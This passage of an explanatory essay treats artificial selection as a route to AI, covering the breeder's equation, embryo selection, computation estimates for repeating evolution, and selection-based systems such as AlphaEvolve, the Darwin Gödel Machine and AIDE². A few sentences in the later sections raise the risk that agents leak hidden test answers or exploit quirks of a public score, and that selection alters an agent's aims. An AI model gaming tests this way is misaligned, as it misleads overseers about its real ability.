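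Nobody in this dispute denies that Belyaev's foxes became tamer or that the change was heritable, but the claim that floppy ears and white coats came with tameness is doubtful. The general case for correlated responses doesn't depend on the foxes, because the guppies provide better evidence.

### Breeding people, as a thought experiment

The same equation applies to people, and the idea of breeding them has a cruel history: in the twentieth century, officials with eugenic aims forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the United States and about 400,000 in Nazi Germany, where the state went on to murder disabled patients. Strictly as a thought experiment, suppose that only the top tenth of a population by IQ had children. IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the heritability is 0.5, then

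response = 1.75 × 0.5 × 15 ≈ 13 points per generation.

The parents would average about 126 and their children about 113. A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, so the gain is roughly half a point a year.

Multiplying 13 by the number of generations would exaggerate the later gains. Parents who all come from the top tenth are more alike than people in general, so their children have less genetic variation and the next round of selection achieves less. This is called the Bulmer effect, and it occurs even if no gene variant is lost. With the numbers above, and assuming that very many genes each have a small effect, the second generation would gain about 11 points and later ones a little over 10 each. Over a longer period, the useful variants would either spread to everyone or be lost by chance, and further progress would then depend on new mutations. Tryon's rats, which came from a much smaller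 population, had almost stopped responding to selection after seven generations.

On paper, ten generations of this selection would take the average IQ past 200, but it is also unclear what that score would mean. IQ scores rank people against each other, and a score of 130 means doing better than about 98% of people. By the same formula, only one person in tens of billions would score 200, so there is nobody to calibrate a test against at that level. The calculation also leaves out correlated responses, which are changes in other traits that share genes with test scores. These could include health and temperament.

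The fastest variant proposed for humans is to choose among embryos instead of choosing parents. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple implants the one with the highest predicted score. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated the gains as follows.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
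|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 |

The single-generation rows follow from assuming that the predicted scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. That is half the standard deviation for the whole population, because siblings share much of their inheritance. The best of ten embryos scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the group's mean, a gain of about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain.

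A heritability of 0.5 would also give a standard deviation of 7.5 if the laboratory could measure the genetic contribution perfectly, but real predictors are much worse. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit for choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 points, based on how much of the variation in test scores common genetic differences could explain. Shulman and Bostrom themselves expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

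Each round of selection still takes a human generation, unless the embryos' cells can supply the next round's eggs and sperm. In *iterated embryo selection*, a laboratory would select embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these into new embryos and select again. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could fit several generations into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, and might raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells.

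The procedure would be faster because nobody in the intermediate generations would be born, but this also means that nobody would take an intelligence test until the end. Every round would select embryos using a prediction derived from ordinary people, and with each round the embryos would differ more from those people. If the prediction began to fail after the second round, the laboratory might not find out for decades.

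### Counting generations

Selection on a computer doesn't have to wait for offspring to grow up. At one generation an hour, a computer completes about 263,000 generations in 30 years, which is roughly the length of one human generation. The same number of human generations would take about eight million years. This advantage depends entirely on how long each generation takes on the computer, and that can't be less than the time needed for the longest test.

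| Length of one generation | Generations in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 15.8 million |
| 1 hour | about 263,000 |
| 1 day | about 11,000 |
| 1 month | 360 |
| 1 year | 30 |
| 25 to 30 years (people) | about 1 |

More computers let a developer test more candidates at once, but they do not shorten a test that has to run for a month. A year-long test, such as the earlier example of managing a company, would remove most of the speed advantage over biology.

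A population's total gain depends on the gain per generation as well as the number of generations. The breeder's equation gives the gain per generation, and any of its three factors can shrink towards zero. Suppose each generation gains 1% less than the one before it. The total can never exceed a hundred times the first generation's gain, and a computer running one generation an hour will reach 99% of that limit in about 19 days. The remaining three decades would add the last 1%. Fresh mutations can keep a population improving for longer, but only if some of them help and the score reflects the improvement. On the all-or-nothing version of the 20-digit problem, most generations make no progress.

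The count also leaves out population size. A computer that tests ten candidates an hour gets through 2.6 million in 30 years, whereas more than 100 million babies are born every year. So the 263,000 figure shows that computers remove one limit on breeding, the long time between generations. How much they could then achieve depends on how much useful variation there is and how hard it is to find.

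### When offspring inherit what their parents learned

Computers can also let a generation pass on what it has learned. A rat's pups do not inherit its knowledge of a maze, but a developer can copy a trained neural network with everything it has learned. In their November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation that differ mainly in what one generation passes to the next.

Their model begins with a sudden change in the environment. One individual in ten thousand already behaves in the way that now works best, and the rest follow the old habit. Under *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, so the population adapts only as the descendants of those few outbreed the rest. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, the others also learn and pass on their improved behaviour. In the main example, they close a tenth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation. Under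 *agent-directed* evolution, they also produce variants of themselves before learning, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

Lo and Zhao measured how long the population took to recover 99% of the growth it had lost through outdated behaviour. On average, Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations, Lamarckian evolution 22, and agent-directed evolution 6.2 with just one variant per generation. Darwinian evolution is slower mostly because the adapted individuals are rare. In this example, making them ten times rarer would add about 28 generations but would hardly affect the other two mechanisms.

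The ranking has a condition. If Δ is the growth advantage of the adapted individuals, and λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation, Lamarckian evolution has the faster long-run rate only when

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.078 and λ is 0.10, so the condition only just holds. If learning closed 5% of the gap instead, selection alone would have the higher long-run rate. But learning would still reach the 99% mark first, in about 45 generations, because it takes effect at once, while selection has to spread a rare type first. The condition matters mainly when the population has to get extremely close to the optimum.

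Other assumptions matter more. The model has no mutation, so Darwinian evolution can spread the right behaviour but not discover it. The model also assumes that every variant an agent produces moves in the right direction, with only the distance uncertain. Real attempts to improve an AI system often make it worse, or make it better at the wrong thing, and Lo and Zhao treat the case of a wrong target separately. The figures of 145, 22 and 6.2 are therefore best read as an illustration of why inherited learning can save so much time, not as estimates of how much faster AI will evolve than animals did.

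The model's results are also in generations rather than hours. Producing ten variants per generation instead of one cuts the agent-directed figure from 6.2 generations to 3.9. This saves time if the agent can test all ten at once, but Lo and Zhao show that testing them one after another can cancel the benefit. Suppose testing one variant and completing one round of learning each take one unit of time. Learning alone then takes 22 units to reach the 99% mark. With one variant, each generation takes two units, and the total falls to about 12. With ten variants, each generation takes 11 units, and the total rises to about 43, nearly twice as long as learning alone.

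## How much computation it would take to repeat natural evolution

Short generations help a developer only if there is enough computing power to test each generation's candidates. Natural evolution is the only process of selection that has produced human intelligence, and it did so by selecting among an enormous number of animals. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate those animals.

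### Counting neurons

The amount of computation depends on which organisms are counted. The Earth holds about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms, but a developer does not have to re-evolve the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. If the innovations that matter for AI came after nervous systems appeared, the developer can ignore every organism without neurons. Testing a candidate for intelligence also means running its brain, so the computation required depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of animals.

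Insects dominate animal life on land. Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has. This neuron count is deliberately high, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. The total for insects is 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover birds, mammals, sea creatures and other animals gives 10^25. Humans barely affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

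The developer wants to fit a billion years of evolution into one year, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than evolution did. The last input to the estimate is the amount of computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how detailed the simulation is.

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s to run a billion years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
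| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but only the top of that range matches the inputs. The least demanding model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^25 × 10^9 × 1 = 10^34 FLOP/s. The low end therefore seems to be a thousand times too low.

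Correcting this error strengthens the paper's conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even a century of such progress would not close the gap. A century at that rate multiplies speed by about 10^15, which would just about reach 10^31 FLOP/s but still fall a thousand times short of the corrected figure of 10^34.

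### Counting worms

A second estimate, based on different animals, comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The report tried to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It compared the computation needed for training with six biological quantities, or anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32, roughly 10^24 FLOP. The largest was the *evolution anchor*, the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past.

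Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating natural evolution would take 10^41 FLOP, in a calculation quoted by Sempere (2022) in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. For nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people, and the typical animal with neurons was tiny. Cotra therefore assumed a population of 10^21 animals, each performing about as much computation as a nematode worm, which she put at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP/s, compared with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s for today's seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Multiplying the animals' rate by a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, gives the total.

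This is almost the same as the corrected low end of the earlier range. If simulating each of 10^25 neurons takes 1 FLOP/s, the total is also 10^25 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP over a billion years. The factor of three comes from rounding. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures assume that a neuron model that needs very little computation is good enough. If evolving intelligence required Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, the total would be about a million times higher.

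An estimate based on energy would avoid this assumption. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) converts the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or body, which gives upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP. These limits look far too low. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, or about 5 × 10^33 joules in a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts would turn that much energy into nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP. Sunlight could have powered far more computation than either estimate, so the energy limit does little to narrow the range.

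### The gap

Developers usually report the size of a training run in total FLOP rather than FLOP/s. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a one-year run at the published range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s would take about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The correction raises the low end to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, estimated in September 2025 that the largest training run so far had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, hundreds of times the computation in a human upbringing. Repeating evolution would take 12 to 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than that training run on the published range, or 15 to 25 with the correction.

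According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at Cotra's forecast, the computation available for AI training runs has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a run in late 2026 might use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Closing a gap of 15 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years, and closing one of 25 would take about 45.

Nobody could pay for that growth at prices close to today's. Cotra gives an example in which 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs $2.25 million. At the same price, 10^41 FLOP would cost about $8 × 10^23, several billion times what the world economy produces in a year. Computing has become cheaper since 2020, but not by enough to change this comparison much.

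### What a developer could skip

These figures are for copying evolution as it happened, and a developer would try to use less computation. Natural selection did not specifically favour intelligence and often worked against it. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature, and an animal likely to die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of the selection on Earth was for unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites that kept evolving ways round them. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring.

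A developer could use less computation than natural evolution by rewarding only intelligence, setting tests that gradually get harder, and no longer trying changes that never work. Skipping cell chemistry also saves computation, but both estimates already include that saving because they count only nervous systems. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) puts the total closer to 10^50 operations if reading genes and building proteins count as computation.

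Shorter tests might save more computation. An animal's brain runs for its whole life, but a developer may be able to judge a candidate in much less time. If a test lasts a thousandth of a lifetime, the computation needed falls by three orders of magnitude.

Shulman and Bostrom say that all this could reduce the total by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", but that they can find no good basis even for a rough estimate. The next table shows how the computation needed to repeat evolution would compare, after reductions of different sizes, with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest run in Epoch AI's estimate.

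| Saving | Starting from 3 × 10^41 FLOP | Starting from 3 × 10^51 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10^14 times the largest run | 6 × 10^24 times |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6 billion times | 6 × 10^19 times |
| 10 orders | 60,000 times | 6 × 10^14 times |
| 25 orders | easily affordable | just affordable |

In the most favourable case, the developer needs to cut the computation by about 15 orders of magnitude. One way would be to reduce the number of simulated neurons, the length of each test and the number of generations by a factor of 100,000 each. None of these cuts is obviously impossible, but they could interfere with each other. For example, a smaller population contains fewer useful variants, so it may need more generations to make the same progress.

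Hannun describes a similar trade-off in choosing where to begin. Starting with something close to lifeless chemistry requires few assumptions but wastes much computation on uninteresting results. Starting later takes less computation, but the developer must build in guesses about what matters, and a wrong guess may rule out what they are looking for. Hannun suggests that a digital equivalent of simple multicellular life may be the best compromise, because such organisms are still fairly simple and evolution on Earth took a very long time to produce them.

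### Paying for the world as well

Repeating natural evolution on computers would also require simulating an environment. Sempere objects that the evolution anchor covers the animals' brains but leaves this out. Without something to eat, avoid or compete with, selection would not favor more intelligent simulated worms.

The extra computation needed to simulate the environment depends on how realistic it has to be. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* estimates that doubling the budget of 10^25 FLOP/s would allow each of the 10^21 worms only 10^4 FLOP/s for its surroundings. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card would raise the budget by about seven orders of magnitude. But the commenter doubts that the worms matter much, and thinks it more likely that only the human-sized creatures need detailed surroundings. Ten billion graphics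 cards would then be enough, and would fit within the original budget.

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Sempere's figures but gave up after about 20 hours. They surveyed other people's estimates. The lowest add too little computation to change the total, and the highest is 10^60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

Shulman and Bostrom think such extreme realism is probably unnecessary. An artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning might produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of the African savannah. They point out that AI programs often develop in very abstract settings, such as simple games or worlds of mathematical proofs. But programs may be able to succeed in a simple world without general intelligence, just as they can solve chess problems without it. Letting the candidates control robots in the real world would provide a realistic environment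 without simulation. However, the robots could not move a billion times faster than animals do, so repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

### What the estimate does not predict

The evolution anchor was one part of a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, and Ahuja and Schmidt report that it had a weight of only 10%. The forecast centred on about 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he argued that people had repeatedly tried to predict when AI would arrive by comparing computers with biology, and that this had never worked. He expected engineers to find a different way of building intelligence, so the computation evolution used would reveal little about how much they would need. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

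Events have so far favoured Yudkowsky on the dates. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved the forecast earlier, giving a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Astral Codex Ten argues that the original forecast was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. It assumed that training would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. A later version of the model, run with the measured growth rates, gives a date of around 2030. But the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by 2026, and progress came mostly from more computation and better versions of existing methods. Some forecasters have since stopped basing their estimates on biology. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses AI companies' revenue and AI's effect on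 programmers' productivity to estimate how much computation AI will need.

None of these revisions reduces the computation needed to repeat evolution. They concern models trained mostly by gradient descent, and a better way to train a language model does not necessarily help evolve a mind from random programs. The original forecast allowed for some improvement, with the evolution anchor falling to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100, but that would still be billions of times the largest training run in Epoch AI's estimate.

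Yudkowsky's objection is also less damaging here than it was to the forecast. If engineers use some other method, the computation needed to repeat evolution is a poor guide to when they will succeed. But this argument is about a developer who does use selection, so that amount is directly relevant. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the anchors as limits on what AI might require. The evolution anchor can serve as an upper limit only under the further assumption that evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky.

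### Whether the Earth was lucky

The estimates so far are for one run of evolution on one planet. If only one planet in a million with life goes on to produce human-level intelligence, a developer who copied the process faithfully would need about a million runs on average, which would increase the computation needed by six orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom also consider a much worse case, in which the odds are 1 in 10^1000 and no conceivable computer would be enough.

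The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not rule out very low odds of it evolving, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where it had, however rare such planets are. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, illustrates this observation selection effect by contrasting intelligence with sonar. People could have lived on a planet without sonar, and probably would have if it were extremely hard to evolve, so its presence in bats is some evidence that it is not so hard.

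Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under one leading proposal, the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. Under the other, the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), the fact that you exist is also a reason, other things being equal, to favour theories on which there are many observers.

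A coin toss shows the difference. If the coin lands heads, someone creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, they create a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms without knowing its number. With SSA alone, heads and tails are equally likely. With SIA, tails is a hundred times more likely, because it creates a hundred times as many people. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten. All of the people created after heads are in those rooms, compared with only 1% of those created after tails, so this favours heads by a hundred to one. The probability of heads is now 100/101 with SSA alone and 1/2 with SIA.

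The same reasoning applies to planets. If SSA's reference class is evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that is common or almost unheard of. Their existence is then no evidence either way. SIA strongly favours easy evolution, because it produces far more observers. Someone who began by thinking that easy evolution and the 1 in 10^1000 case were equally likely would end up considering easy evolution about 10^1000 times more likely. (There are limits to this, since if intelligence usually evolved quickly, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours.)

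If the self-indication assumption (SIA) is right, luck is no longer much of an objection to the evolutionary argument. But this conclusion would hold despite almost any evidence from biology, which some philosophers find hard to accept. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like themselves should become certain that they exist. Anyone who rejects SIA for these reasons has to look more closely at the history of life.

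### Octopuses and locks

One kind of evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches of evolution. The observation selection effect ensures that people will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but it does not ensure that they will find it in octopuses. Evolving an octopus from a worm-like ancestor therefore cannot be extraordinarily difficult, at least on Earth.

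This evidence does not cover every step in the evolution of human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have required a great deal of luck. Octopus brains may also work in a way that could never be scaled up to a human level, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general mind. No other species has independently reached a human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, and humans have already driven many species to extinction.

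The timing of human evolution is a different kind of evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Suppose that intelligence requires several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. This is like a burglar having one hour to pick five locks, when we hear only about burglars who succeed. For them, a lock that would usually take a million years must have opened within the hour, and on average it takes about as long as one that would usually take ten hours. The successful burglars' times therefore reveal little about how hard the hardest locks are.

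They do reveal something about how many there are, because a burglar with many hard locks to open will usually finish close to the end of the hour. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. If a planet stays habitable for a total time T, then among planets where intelligence evolves,

share with intelligence by time t = (t/T)^n

The Earth will probably remain habitable for a little over a billion more years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. Among planets where intelligence evolves while they are habitable, the share that would have it by that stage is 51% (0.8^3) with three hard steps, 21% with seven, and about 1% with twenty. Twenty steps would make humans surprisingly early, so there were probably no more than about seven. The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years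 since humans and chimpanzees separated.

A developer who can supply artificial neurons that work well enough does not need to repeat any hard steps that came before nervous systems. But the model limits only how many hard steps there were, and not how hard each one was. A single step between a crow's intelligence and a human's could have had odds of 1 in 10^1000 and still fit the timing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without SIA, the evidence is mixed and gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve.

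Even if the Earth was not lucky, selection from scratch needs at least 15 orders of magnitude more computation than the largest run in Epoch AI's estimate, unless the developer finds large savings. Bad luck or a demanding environment would further increase the computation needed. Savings that large are possible, but nobody has demonstrated them or found a reliable way to predict them. The assumption that computing power is cheap enough is therefore unsupported for a developer who starts from scratch, though it may hold for one who starts from an existing model.

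## Selection that starts from trained language models

A developer who starts from an existing language model can skip most of the computation in those estimates. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, mostly by gradient descent on a huge amount of human writing, including computer code. Researchers now use these models to generate the variation in evolutionary searches. The model takes a program as input and outputs a change to it, whereas older methods altered a few symbols at random.

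*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early system of this kind, Evolution through Large Models, as using language models for "intelligent mutation". This helps when several changes must be made together, which random mutation very rarely did in the 20-digit problem. A programmer who understands why three lines of code depend on each other will change them all at once, and a language model can often do the same. Turing's experimenter could similarly trace a weakness to its cause and think of a cure.

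Even informed edits are often bad. In one of the experiments below, about half of the edits left the program unable to do its basic job. But a search can tolerate many failures if it needs only a few dozen attempts to find something useful.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that a computer can score automatically. In the procedure set out by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the fitness function. The system then repeats five steps:

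1. Archive. A database holds earlier programs with their scores. It keeps good programs of different kinds, so that one early success does not crowd out everything else.
2. Choice of parent. The system picks one program to modify and several others as inspiration.
3. Proposed edit. It puts these programs, their scores and any background material into a prompt, and a language model replies with replacement lines of code. The system used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for most suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
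4. Test. The new program runs on easy cases first, and goes on to harder ones only if it does well.
5. Retention. Promising programs enter the database with their scores, and can become parents later.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the language model introducing variation and the user's test acting as the fitness function.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly when they run neural networks. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that can multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of individual numbers. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. It started with a standard program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication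 methods, and evolved that program through 15 mutations. The evolved program was better at gradient descent and used it to find the new method.

Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle.

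To separate the effect of selection from that of the language model, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, so no improvement could build on an earlier one. It did worse on both problems they tried. A version that used only a small language model also did worse on the matrix problem. Selection and a strong source of variation both seem to matter.

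FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. This also suggests that stronger models help, though other differences between the two systems may explain part of the drop. With so few proposals, AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computer time on a single test. A thousand tests of that length would take more than 11 years on one machine, or about four days if the work divided evenly among a thousand machines.

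Other developers can also use the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still do much of the work. In its *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud tells users to supply code that already works and only needs to perform better. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it towards valid solutions. This qualifies the claim that a developer who uses selection does not need to understand how minds work. AlphaEvolve's users did not have to know how to solve their problems, but they did have to know how to recognise a solution and explain that to a computer. This is easy for matrix multiplication, but nobody has written an equally reliable test for general intelligence.

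### The Darwin Gödel Machine

While AlphaEvolve works on whatever program its user gives it, the Darwin Gödel Machine works on its own *coding agent*, a language model plus the ordinary code that lets the model open files, run commands and try again after a mistake. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Because such proofs are almost never possible in practice, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

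Their archive began with one simple agent, which could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files. In each round the system chose a parent from the archive by a weighted lottery:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c)

Here *a* is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and *c* is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks and another solves 20%, and neither has any children. Their weights are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the first agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the first agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, almost the same as the second agent's.

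A separate language model then read the record of a task that the parent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent wrote the improvement into its own code, which produced a child. Each child first attempted ten tasks, to check that it could still edit code. Those that passed attempted 50 more, and on the main benchmark the most promising children attempted another 140.

The archive kept every child that still worked, even if it scored lower than its parent, so most of the selection happened in the choice of parents. Keeping lower-scoring agents let the system continue a line of descent after its scores dropped. On the main benchmark, two ancestors of the final winner scored worse than their own parents.

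Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost around $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, so testing probably accounted for more than half of the total.

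The system improved the agent's tools and workflow. For example, the agent became able to replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from a sample of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
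| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keep only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always choose the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the agents barely improved, because each bad change made the next improvement harder. Selecting agents strictly by score also worked less well than sometimes selecting weaker ones.

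The winning scores probably include some luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the original agent scored 14.0% and 14.2%. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared, much as the offspring of the best tomato plants kept only part of their parents' advantage. The remaining gain is still large, and three separate runs on Polyglot gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

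Another possible weakness is that the model suggesting improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have passed the answers on to the agents. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

### Whether this is breeding a mind

The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, and only the code and instructions around the model evolved. Zhang and colleagues considered letting agents also retrain the model, but left this for future work because of the computation required.

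One of their experiments shows how separate the two parts are. They took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced the model with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The evolved code raised the new model's score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The inherited improvements survived a complete replacement of the part that does the thinking, so it would be misleading to say that the Darwin Gödel Machine bred a mind. A closer comparison is a workshop that keeps improving its tools and its manual while the same person does the work. (The improvements did not always transfer so well. Agents evolved on Polyglot with a different model raised the scores of both Claude models by little more than one point.)

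If the model had any learned goals, most of them came from its original training, and 80 rounds of selection on the surrounding code could not change the parameters that held them. Selection could still change what the whole agent tried to do, because a new instruction or checking step can direct the same model towards a different outcome. But these changes were in ordinary code, so people could at least read them to check whether selection had altered the agent's aims.

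Selection can also act on a model's parameters. Evolution strategies, which Salimans and colleagues used on small networks in 2017, now work on language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted models with billions of parameters using only 30 altered copies per generation, and their method outperformed standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. This fits Salimans and colleagues' view that the number of parameters does not by itself make a problem hard, since a model that already knows arithmetic may need only a small adjustment.

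A second approach is closer to ordinary breeding. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2025) mixed the parameters of three existing models, one trained for Japanese and two for mathematics. They used selection to set the proportions of the mixture. The best offspring solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while none of the parents solved more than 30%. The search was manageable because it was for a modest number of mixing proportions rather than billions of separate parameters.

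These methods do change the model, so they could also change any goals it has. But they rely just as heavily on gradient descent, which produced the parent models and did nearly all of the learning. Selection then made a limited adjustment for a particular task.

Selection could also shape a model's parameters less directly. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future language models on what AlphaEvolve achieves, so that the next model can do unaided what the present one does only with a long search. Gradient descent would then build the results of selection into the model's parameters.

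### An agent that improves a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that applies selection to an agent that does AI research. In the inner loop, the research agent edits code for a task, such as training a model to make predictions, and sees a public score after each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code.

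AIDE² adopts a rewritten agent only if it beats the best earlier version on data that the research agent never sees. This makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting quirks of the public score. Each version also gets the same budget for each task, so it cannot win by spending more. The language models in both loops stay fixed.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven of them became the new best version. The hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the first run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection tests.

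The eight days of selection depended on the engineers' two years of work rather than replacing it. The outer agent, which wrote all the rewrites, was the engineers' own agent running on a more capable model.

The first research agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The final one divides its effort among five strategies and sends the language model much shorter prompts, which leaves more of the budget for new attempts. It also has a rule for avoiding solutions that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on earlier runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. The rule seems to have survived because it was in the same code as changes that did help, and animals carry useless genes for similar reasons.

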